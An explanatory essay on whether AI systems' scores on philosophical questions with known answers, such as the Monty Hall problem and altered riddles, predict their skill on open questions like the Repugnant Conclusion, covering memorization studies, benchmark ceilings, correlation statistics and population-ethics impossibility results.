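# Whether AI Skill on Philosophical Questions with Known Answers Predicts Skill on Open Ones

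## Closed and open questions in philosophy

Philosophers study some questions that have known answers and many that do not. They can check an answer to a logic puzzle or a probability problem by proof or calculation, but they have no such check for whether moral facts exist or how to weigh the interests of people who might never be born. Researchers can score an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the questions with known answers, and recent systems do well on many of them. But people also want to know how far to trust these systems on the open questions.

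The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle that Steve Selvin posed in a letter to the *American Statistician* in 1975. A game show contestant faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. Should she switch? The standard version assumes that the car is equally likely to be behind any door, that the host always reveals a goat behind a door she did not pick and always offers the switch, and that he chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time, so the probability that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3. Once he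 has opened door 3, the car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1, so she should switch, which wins two times in three.

One question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, is whether a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. In 1984, Derek Parfit first stated what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Repugnant Conclusion*). Several arguments lead to this conclusion, but most people find it hard to accept. Parfit was still suggesting ways to avoid it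 more than thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016).

People also argued about the Monty Hall problem. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, about 10,000 readers wrote in, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates, and most told her that she was wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős did not accept her answer until he saw a computer simulation. A simulation can't settle the dispute over the Repugnant Conclusion, because the two sides disagree about what to count.

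A question is closed if people can settle it by proof or calculation, or if nearly everyone who has studied it agrees on the answer. A question is open if it has no agreed answer and no agreed method for reaching one, so disagreement alone does not make a question open. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) draws almost the same line with the term "conceptual question". A conceptual question has no answer that anyone can realistically look up or check and no widely accepted method for resolving it, yet people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. This definition excludes questions such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had, because the evidence is out of reach and argument does not help. It also excludes the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians agree that a proof or disproof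 would resolve it. They would call it an open problem, but it is not an open question in the sense used here.

### A scale from theorem to open question

Most philosophical questions are more open than the Monty Hall problem and less open than the Repugnant Conclusion, and a single subject can include both open and closed questions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where it is a conceptual question which properties a voting rule should have, but whether a given list of properties is inconsistent can be settled by proof.

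Suppose a club with three members wants its ranking of three candidates to meet two conditions: the club ranks one candidate above another whenever a majority of members does, and the ranking contains no cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the members rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Following the majorities would produce a cycle, so no rule can meet both conditions for every possible set of voters. This result is a theorem, which puts it at the closed end of the scale, but the proof doesn't help the club decide which condition to drop.

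Puzzles with agreed solutions, like Monty Hall, come next on the scale. Unlike theorems, they require someone to first turn a story into mathematics. The version in *Parade* did not state the host's rule for choosing a door, which affects the answer. If he opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. The same is true if he always opens the rightmost door he is allowed to open and that turns out to be door 3. But people who have worked through the puzzle agree on which answer goes with which rules.

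A conditional question is about what follows if some theory is right. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, describes philosophers who propose a theory of right action such as "maximize net pleasure" and then test it on a trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. If all six lives hold about the same amount of pleasure and the choice has no other effects, diverting the trolley is right under the theory. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and pushing him is also right under the theory. A student can get full marks on both cases while thinking the theory is false. Cooper and colleagues accordingly treat "what does theory X recommend?" as a factual question.

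Some questions are formally clear and still disputed. The best known is Sleeping Beauty, which Arnold Zuboff devised in the 1980s. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and at the second waking she doesn't remember the first. She knows the whole procedure. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one-half, because the coin is fair and waking teaches her nothing, since she already knew she would wake at least once. Others answer one-third. If the experimenters repeat the procedure 100 times and get 50 heads and 50 tails, she wakes 150 times, and only 50 of those wakings follow heads. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which calculation should determine her confidence, and more arithmetic doesn't settle that.

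The Repugnant Conclusion belongs at the far end, along with the question of which condition the voting club should drop. Both are matters of premise choice, which means deciding which starting assumptions to accept rather than deriving what follows from them. A question's place on the scale does not depend on its difficulty. Mathematicians have failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, yet it lies close to the theorem end, whereas a child can understand the footbridge case and have a view about it.

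### How much philosophers disagree

The largest source of figures is the PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report its 2020 edition in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They put 100 questions to philosophers around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they invited (23%) completed the survey. The percentages below leave out people who skipped a question or felt too unfamiliar with it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so some rows add up to more than 100%.

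| Question | Share who accept or lean toward each answer |
|---|---|
| Trolley problem: divert it? | Divert 63.4%, don't 13.3%, other 23.4% |
| Footbridge: push the man? | Push 22.0%, don't 56.0%, other 22.0% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (moral realism) 62.1%, no (anti-realism) 26.1%, other 11.8% |
| What makes acts right? | Duties (deontology) 32.1%, consequences 30.6%, good character (virtue ethics) 37.0%, other 18.2% |
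| Newcomb's problem | One box 31.2%, two boxes 39.0%, other 30.2% |
| Sleeping Beauty | One-third 27.7%, one-half 18.6%, other 53.4% |

The trolley rows show that a conditional answer settles little. The pleasure-maximizing theory implies the same verdict in both cases, but philosophers as a group do not give the same verdict in both. Even what a philosopher meant can be contested. Philosophers disagree about whether Immanuel Kant believed in one world or in two (one of appearances and one of things in themselves), with 45.4% choosing one and 34.9% choosing two. This suggests that conditional questions stay near the closed end only where the theory is exact.

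In Newcomb's problem, listed in the table, a person can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A very good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking only that one, but people who take only the closed box tend to leave much richer.

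Specialists sometimes come closer to agreement than the profession as a whole. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the answers by field. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered Newcomb's problem, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one. The post calls these specialists "astonishingly wrong here", judging by who ends up with more money. This kind of disagreement can last indefinitely, since no result would prove either side wrong. On Sleeping Beauty, 54% of decision theorists chose one-third, but only 13 answered. Across all respondents, about 40% called themselves agnostic or undecided on that question. Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right, are spread across its three main theories much as other philosophers are.

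Agreement has not increased much over time either. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of philosophers who responded in both 2009 and 2020 and found that most swings toward or away from a view were under 2%. These figures measure opinion among philosophers, most of them from the English-speaking analytic tradition. They would be evidence about the answers only if philosophers tended to converge on the truth over time. Bourget and Chalmers say it is not clear that they do, and do not claim that the survey is a guide to which views are right.

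### The inference from one to the other

Suppose an AI system answers almost every closed question correctly. One might argue from this record that the system reasons well, that open questions also call for good reasoning, and that its answers to them therefore deserve some trust.

People often infer future skill from past performance, as when they trust a weather forecaster because of her past forecasts. Her record covers the same subject as her next forecast, and within a day everyone will know whether that forecast was right. An AI system's record on probability puzzles covers a different subject from population ethics, and its answers on population ethics will never be checked that way.

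People still infer skill on open questions from skill on closed ones because an AI's record on closed questions is the evidence they have. Carlsmith points out that in other fields where evidence is scarce, such as long-range forecasting, people can at least grade shorter forecasts or old ones. In ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". He also expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that nobody can answer for them. His main example is manipulation. A highly capable system talking with people would constantly have to judge which ways of influencing them are acceptable, sometimes in situations too complicated to explain to a human. It could not always ask, because its wording might influence the answer.

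The inference also has some merit. Carlsmith lists logic and mathematics among the skills philosophy draws on. He suggests that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning, using some rules of thumb from subjects with correct answers, such as a preference for simple theories. If so, a record on closed questions would be informative. But his list also includes a good forecaster's calibration, creativity, and a poet's sensitivity to language, and a score on closed questions might be very weak evidence of those. The inference is also weak for skill at choosing premises, because most closed questions come with their premises already fixed.

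### Three things "reliable" could mean

Whether a record is good evidence depends on what the system is supposed to be reliable at, and "reliable" can mean at least three things when the question is open.

The most natural meaning of skill on open questions is that the system usually reaches the true answer. Showing this directly would require counting its correct answers, which takes an answer key. The majority view among philosophers cannot serve as one, for the reason Bourget and Chalmers give. The alternative is to infer skill from the system's record on closed questions, which requires an argument that whatever produces true answers about doors and coins also produces them about right and wrong. Skill in this sense also requires that open questions have true answers. About a quarter of the philosophers surveyed lean toward denying that ethical questions do, at least in the sense moral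 realists have in mind.

Carlsmith uses a different standard, the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. In the kind of reflection he has in mind, a philosopher starts with intuitions about cases, proposes a principle that fits most of them, and then revises both until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. He thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to a question such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people may still care a great deal that the extension be recognizably theirs. Applying this standard requires evidence about people as much as about the system. Researchers would need to know how human judgements change under reflection, and whose reflection counts, since Carlsmith grants that different people might reach different conclusions. A system with a perfect score in logic could still reflect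 quite differently from humans. The score is also evidence only of ability, which Carlsmith expects advanced systems to acquire more or less by default. He worries more about disposition, meaning whether a system that can do philosophy in a way humans would endorse actually does so.

In the least demanding sense, an AI system is skilled at open questions if it reasons well, whatever it concludes. Cooper and colleagues, who built a dataset of expert ratings of arguments, argue that people can judge philosophical arguments more easily, and with less disagreement, than conclusions. They imagine Alice defending utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob might object that it clashes with most people's reactions to trolley cases, or that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still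 see that the trolley objection is more central, and that the infinity objection loses nearly all its force if Alice restricted her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that this thesis is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is mostly that both sides of long-running debates tend to recognize the same arguments as important, and that textbooks teach those arguments for that reason.

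Experts can directly assess a system's reasoning on open questions by reading and marking what it writes. Its record on closed questions is clearly relevant to at least part of that mark. Spotting an invalid step in an argument about free will is much like spotting one in a proof, but judging which objection is central is less similar to anything in a proof. Predicting these marks is also less valuable than predicting correct answers, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer could both earn top marks for their reasoning about Newcomb's problem while recommending opposite choices.

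## What a strong record on closed questions measures

An AI system's record on closed questions is a set of scores, each counting the questions it answered correctly. Most systems with strong records are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text. An LLM can answer the Monty Hall problem by working out where the car probably is, or by repeating a solution from its training text, where the puzzle appears many times. Both methods get the same score, but only the first would help with an open question, which has no accepted solution to repeat.

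### Famous puzzles with a new answer

Researchers can find out whether a model remembers an answer or works it out by changing a famous puzzle so that the famous answer becomes wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* to the Monty Hall problem, where the famous answer is to switch doors. Their three doors hide a car and two sheep, and a billionaire who has lost one of the sheep will pay a fortune to get it back. The contestant wants that sheep and would recognize it, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. Suppose she picks door 1. The host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both other doors do, and she sees that it is the ordinary one. He then offers to let her switch.

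If the billionaire's sheep is behind door 1, which has probability 1/3, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep, so the host has to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the car is behind door 1, he reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The ordinary sheep can't be behind door 1, because she has just seen it behind another door. Door 1 is therefore twice as likely as the other closed door to hide the sheep she wants, so she should stay. Several models answered that she should switch.

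Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 exercises from a university probability textbook, but 0.59 on 20 problems that need only elementary probability and that they chose or wrote because intuitive answers to them tend to be wrong. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the 20, at 0.84. Part of the gap may come from harder problems rather than from memorization, so they also compared classic paradoxes with disguised versions that kept the structure and changed the story. Models did almost perfectly on nearly all of the classics, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognized the classics despite the disguise, so the true effect of memorization may be larger.

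For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues altered 30 riddles from the internet. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and there is no trick. Nine LLMs answered each riddle ten times and averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, where 90.8% of their errors came from looking for a trick. A hundred people recruited at Princeton University averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not hard.

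| Model | Original riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4 | 38.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1 | 53.4 |

The scores in the table are estimates that adjust for differences between riddles, so their averages don't exactly match the raw percentages. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on the original riddles and the worst on the altered versions.

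Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Models that reproduced more of the riddles almost exactly also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. This is strong evidence that the high scores on the originals came partly from recall.

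Models might also fail altered puzzles because they can't do the simpler reasoning. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by making trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. In one original, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colors and adds two to the third. Adding two changes a count's remainder when divided by 3 in the same way as subtracting one, so a meeting shifts all three remainders equally. The remainders start out different (1, 0 and 2), so they always stay different. If all 45 chameleons were one color, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, which all have remainder 0.

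The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could become one color, but it used the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never showed how they could do it. Its response still counts as a success if only the final answer is scored.

The ten models averaged about 80% on the original puzzles and 44% on the trivial ones. For 64 of the trivial puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as one about fans of rival football teams who convert each other. Every model they tested on these versions did better than it had on the trivial puzzles in the old wording. So the models could often do the simple reasoning, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused errors.

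Other studies of altered puzzles have found similar results. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the classics, but the best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.7% of the variants. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) paired 158 simple problems, mostly at elementary school level, with subtly changed versions, and accuracy often dropped by more than 60%. Everyday habits can also mislead models. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby place, such as a car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on these questions.

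### How much of the record is memory

Some of these failures come from the conditions of the test. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, which may have made errors on the tricks more likely. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' tests, o3, which reasons before answering, solved twice as many variants as GPT-4o, which does not. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% on the altered riddles. The newest models in these studies are also several releases behind the newest ones of autumn 2026.

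Puzzle tests can be faulty too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the river-crossing puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The earlier test added more and more pairs but kept a boat that holds three people. The puzzle then has no solution for more than five pairs, so some of the recorded failures were on impossible tasks. Fascendini and colleagues found a milder problem in their own test. They had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but some riddles had other valid answers, so they accepted those too.

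The best evidence against a pure memory account comes from tasks that no model could have read about. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments where players must work out the rules by exploring. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, compares the model with people who finished each level. With a setup that carried its earlier reasoning forward, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It is hard to see how recall could produce that. But on the same day, the model scored 99.9% with this setup and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard one. Scores therefore also depend on elicitation, the prompts and conditions researchers use to get a model to show what it can do.

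Recall is harder to detect in ethics than in the Monty Hall problem, where researchers can test for it with an altered version that has a provable answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests several wordings of the trolley problem. One tells the model that it knows the Trolley Problem. Another describes the runaway trolley without naming the problem, because the name might trigger a trained default answer instead of any weighing of the case. A few moral cases can also be altered to have a clear answer. If the five people on the main track are already dead and the person on the side track is alive, nearly everyone would agree that the lever should not be pulled. Most contested cases have no altered version with an agreed verdict, so a model that recites a position in population ethics can look just like one that has thought it through.

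### Tests that every strong model passes

The second limit on the record is that many closed tests have become too easy to tell the strongest models apart. OpenAI claims in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and has reached the top of that test. Avena and colleagues cite a report that LLMs reached 95% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. On their own textbook exercises, nine of the 16 model configurations scored above 99%.

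If one model would get 99% of all possible questions of some type right and another would get 97%, the weaker model makes three times as many mistakes, but the expected difference on a 50-question test is only one question. The weaker model will tie or beat the stronger one by chance nearly 40% of the time. With harder questions, on which the two models would get 70% and 50%, this would happen only about 2% of the time. A test separates models best when they get a fair number of questions wrong.

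A test that all strong models pass still helps rule out weak ones, but it no longer shows much about how the models that pass compare.

Some closed tests have not reached this point. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) draws on Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles and check each other's answers. On a shared set of 255 puzzles, GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, while 17 of the puzzles went unsolved by all nine models tested. As of mid-2026, Claude Fable had scored 81.9% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. That was just below the 83.7% average of nine people, a group too small for the difference to mean much.

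A test that still separates models may do so for reasons that have little to do with philosophy. *Puzzling-Bench* requires world knowledge and lateral thinking as well as multi-step reasoning, and a model could gain ten points from wordplay alone. Scores also depend on how testers count unfinished answers. When slow models ran out of time on some puzzles, leaving those puzzles out made the models look more accurate than they were, presumably because the unfinished puzzles were harder than average.

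### How questions become closed

Philosophical questions become closed when people find a way to settle them. Physics and psychology grew out of philosophy as people found methods for answering some of its questions. A single puzzle can also be partly settled. In Sleeping Beauty, people agree on the arithmetic but still dispute how confident she should be that the coin landed heads.

Closed questions are therefore a biased sample of philosophical questions. A hospital that admitted only patients whose diseases have a known cure would have an excellent cure rate, but nobody should expect the same rate for the patients it turned away. Similarly, a score on closed questions measures success on questions that can be settled by proof, calculation or a short explanation, and open questions are the ones that have not been settled so far.

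People who build tests narrow the sample further. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a logically valid answer they had not intended. They also rewrote 43 open-ended variants so that only a few answers were possible. In one variant, a dog crosses a river without getting wet or using a bridge. The original question was how the dog did it, and the new one was whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Malek and colleagues made their new-setting versions only for puzzles whose answer was a number or a category. These choices make marking reliable, but they also remove much of the room for interpretation that open questions leave.

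How much this bias matters depends on why the remaining questions are still open. Some, probably including the Riemann hypothesis, may be like the closed ones but harder, in which case a stronger reasoner should get further with them. Others may be open because the answer depends on which premises one accepts, and being better at deriving conclusions will not settle them. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, which shows that a strong record can extend to questions nobody had answered. But those problems were already near the theorem end of the scale, so solving them is not much evidence about skill at the other end.

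The philosopher Timothy Williamson would object that this draws too sharp a line. He holds that philosophy is a science, like mathematics, and that its methods are not much more different from those of other sciences than the other sciences' methods are from each other. If he is right, solved questions are a better guide to unsolved ones than the hospital analogy suggests. Even so, the altered puzzles are a reason for caution, since a small change to a question turned a near-perfect score into a poor one.

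### Predicting one score from another

Statistics can make the inference from closed to open questions more precise. Suppose researchers give many models a closed test and have experts mark the models' reasoning on open questions. They can put both sets of marks on the same scale by taking each score, subtracting that set's average, and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A model with a standardized score of 2 is 2 standard deviations above average.

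The correlation across models, written r, measures how closely the models' scores on one test follow their scores on the other. It runs from -1 to 1. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, then:

expected open score = r × closed score

Actual open scores scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For a model 2 standard deviations above average on closed questions, an r of 0.6 gives an expected open score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, with a spread of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. An r of 0.2 gives an expected open score of 0.4, with a spread of √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98. The table also covers two other values of r, and its figures are correct only if scores follow a bell curve.

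| Correlation r | Expected open score | Spread | Chance of being above average on open questions | Chance of being at least 2 above average there too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | over 99% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 93% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 66% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 2% |

The predicted open score is closer to average than the closed score unless the correlation is perfect. Part of what puts a model at the top of a closed test, such as having memorized more of the puzzles, doesn't help it elsewhere. The table also shows that even with a weak correlation of 0.2, an excellent closed record raises the chance of being above average on open questions from 50% to 66%. But the model's actual open score remains almost as uncertain as before, since the spread falls only from 1 to 0.98.

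Estimating r is hard because researchers need marks on both closed and open questions. They have these for some tests of moral reasoning, but the marks measure the quality of answers rather than their truth. The estimate also depends on which models researchers include.

### When the models all score alike

Suppose the correlation between skill on closed questions and skill on open ones is 0.6 across all models, from weak to strong. A researcher who tests only the strongest models will find a smaller correlation, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

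An open score has a part that the closed score predicts and a part that it does not. Across all models, the predictable part has a spread of r, and the other part has a spread of √(1 − r²). Now let k be the ratio of the spread of closed scores in the restricted group to their spread among all models. In the restricted group, the spread of the predictable part shrinks to r × k, while the other part varies as much as before. The measured correlation is the predictable spread divided by the total spread:

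r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If the strongest models' closed scores have 0.3 times the full spread, a true correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.18 / √(0.64 + 0.0324), or about 0.22. At 0.1 times the full spread, it falls to about 0.07. A researcher could easily conclude that formal skill has almost nothing to do with skill on open questions, when the models' closed scores were too similar for the connection to show.

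Running the formula backward recovers 0.6 from 0.22, but this works well only with many models. With nine, an observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from about -0.5 to 0.8, and the correction magnifies the error. The formula also assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds outside the restricted group. When models score near a test's ceiling, most of the remaining differences in score are luck, and this noise lowers the correlation further than the restricted range alone does.

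It is also easy to blame range restriction for more than it explains. Scores on the original and altered puzzles provide a check, with the original score standing in for the closed score. The correlation between the two is about 0.74 across the ten models that Malek and colleagues tested, but about 0.04 across the nine in the riddle table. The original scores were only slightly less spread out in the riddle study, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points against 9.3. According to the formula, that difference would lower 0.74 only to about 0.68, so something else must account for most of the gap. The two studies used different sets of models and puzzles, and one model can change a correlation across nine a great deal. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation in the riddle study would be about -0.64.

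### Rank and level

A high correlation shows that models which do better on one test tend to do better on another, but not that any of them does well. On the puzzles of Malek and colleagues, the correlation was 0.74, so the original scores were a decent guide to which models would handle the trivial versions best. Yet the average fell from 80% on the originals to 44% on the trivial versions, and o3, the best model on the trivial versions, got about a quarter of them wrong. Halving every model's score on the trivial versions would leave the correlation at 0.74.

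The prediction formula has the same limit, because it gives a model's score only relative to the average model's. Suppose some open questions have true answers, and models reach them 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average would be right 26% of the time. If the average were 70% and the standard deviation 10 points, the same model would be right 82% of the time. The correlation and the model's rank are the same in both cases, but relying on its answers would be foolish in the first case and fairly reasonable in the second.

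A model that leads on closed questions may not lead on open ones. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.6, a model 2 standard deviations above average on closed questions will, about 70% of the time, do better on open questions than a model 1 standard deviation above average. If the correlation is 0.2, it will do so only about 56% of the time.

A person choosing between two models to consult about population ethics can reasonably pick the one with the better record on closed questions, since even a weak correlation between closed and open skill makes that model more likely to give the better answer. But no correlation with a closed test can show how often the model's answers to such questions are right, which the person needs to know to decide whether to act on them.

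## What formal skill settles in an open question

Most open questions contain closed questions. Someone who works on an open question has to state it exactly, derive what follows from each possible answer, check whether their assumptions contradict each other, and choose which assumptions to accept. A perfect prover would make no mistakes in logic or arithmetic and would find every proof that exists. It would derive every consequence and catch every contradiction, but it is less obvious how much it would help with stating the question or choosing the assumptions. Two problems that philosophers have argued about for decades, one about populations and one about rational choice, show the limits of its help.

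### The mere addition paradox

Parfit reached the Repugnant Conclusion through the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. In the version below, welfare is a number for how well someone's life goes, and any life with welfare above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000 at 40 | 140,000 | 70 |
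| B | 2,000 people at 75 | 150,000 | 75 |

Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

- Mere addition: A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and who make nobody else worse off.
- Sharing: B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
- Quality: A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B.
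- Transitivity: if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

Mere addition, sharing and transitivity together imply that B is better than A, which contradicts quality. So at least one of the four claims is false.

Giving up quality is harder than it may look from B, where 75 is still a good life, because the same steps also apply to B. If we add 2,000 people at 30, replacing that population with 4,000 people at 56.25 raises both the total and the average. Each round doubles the number of people and lowers their welfare by a quarter, and each new population is better than the one before. By transitivity, the population after 16 rounds, about 65.5 million people with a welfare of about 1, is better than A. If A had contained ten billion people, the number in Parfit's statement of the Repugnant Conclusion, the final population would have about 655 trillion.

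A perfect prover could also work out what each theory of population ethics implies about the three populations.

| Theory | Ranking from best to worst | Claim it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: add up everyone's welfare | B (150,000), A+ (140,000), A (100,000) | Quality |
| Average view: take the mean | A (100), B (75), A+ (70) | Mere addition |
| Critical-level view: subtract 60 from each person's welfare, then add up | A (40,000), B (30,000), A+ (20,000) | Mere addition |

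The two theories that reject mere addition also have an unpleasant consequence. Suppose the only choice is between adding 1,000 people at 40 to population A and adding one person at -40, whose life is so full of suffering that it is not worth living. On the critical-level view, the 1,000 people lower the value of the outcome by 20,000 and the one sufferer lowers it by only 100. On the average view, the 1,000 people bring the average down to 70 and the sufferer brings it down to about 99.9. Both theories therefore imply that adding the sufferer is better, a result philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

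The prover can derive all of this, but the derivation doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. A defender of the total view can read Parfit's argument as a proof of the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can read the same argument as a proof that mere addition, sharing or transitivity is false. They agree that every step follows but disagree about whether the premises are more believable than the denial of the conclusion.

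### What a computer has checked

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, avoid the paradox by rejecting transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested this option in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) by encoding the mere addition, sharing and quality claims in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step. When they added transitivity, an automatic proof search found a contradiction among the claims. When they left it out, a tool that searches for examples found a consistent model with three possible worlds.

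Parent and Benzmüller then tried weaker versions of transitivity. Acyclicity, for example, only forbids loops in which every step leads to something strictly better. It allows A to be better than B, B to be better than A+, and A+ to be exactly as good as A, since the last step is not an improvement. Using the software, they confirmed that acyclicity removes the contradiction, so people can keep the other three claims without abandoning transitivity completely. Another weaker version, the interval order condition, does not remove it. They write that the literature had generally overlooked the possibility of weakening transitivity rather than rejecting it.

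The result for a third version, quasi-transitivity, depends on how one defines "best". Quasi-transitivity requires transitivity only where one thing is strictly better than another. An option could count as best if it is at least as good as every alternative, or if no alternative is strictly better than it. These definitions can differ when two options are hard to compare. Under the first definition, quasi-transitivity removes the contradiction. Under the second, the contradiction stays unless there is an infinite series of better and better possible worlds. A perfect prover would find both results, but the choice of definition is part of stating the question, and the prover could not prove which one matches what people mean when they argue about populations.

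### Impossibility theorems

Perhaps a cleverer theory could avoid all the unpleasant consequences at once. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that limit this hope. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one of them, which shows that no ranking of populations meets five conditions together. In rough terms, the conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone better off than anyone in the other, it is better. |
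| General Non-Extreme Priority | A tiny gain for one person does not outweigh very large losses for many others. |
| Non-Elitism | Raising enough badly off people to just below a well-off person's level can make up for a slight loss to that person. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Adding enough sufficiently terrible lives is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many. |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. |

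Mere addition is not among the five principles, so someone who escaped Parfit's paradox by rejecting it still has to reject one of them. Proofs of this type construct a loop. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains that the principles together require each outcome in a series to be better than the next, and that the series ends where it began.

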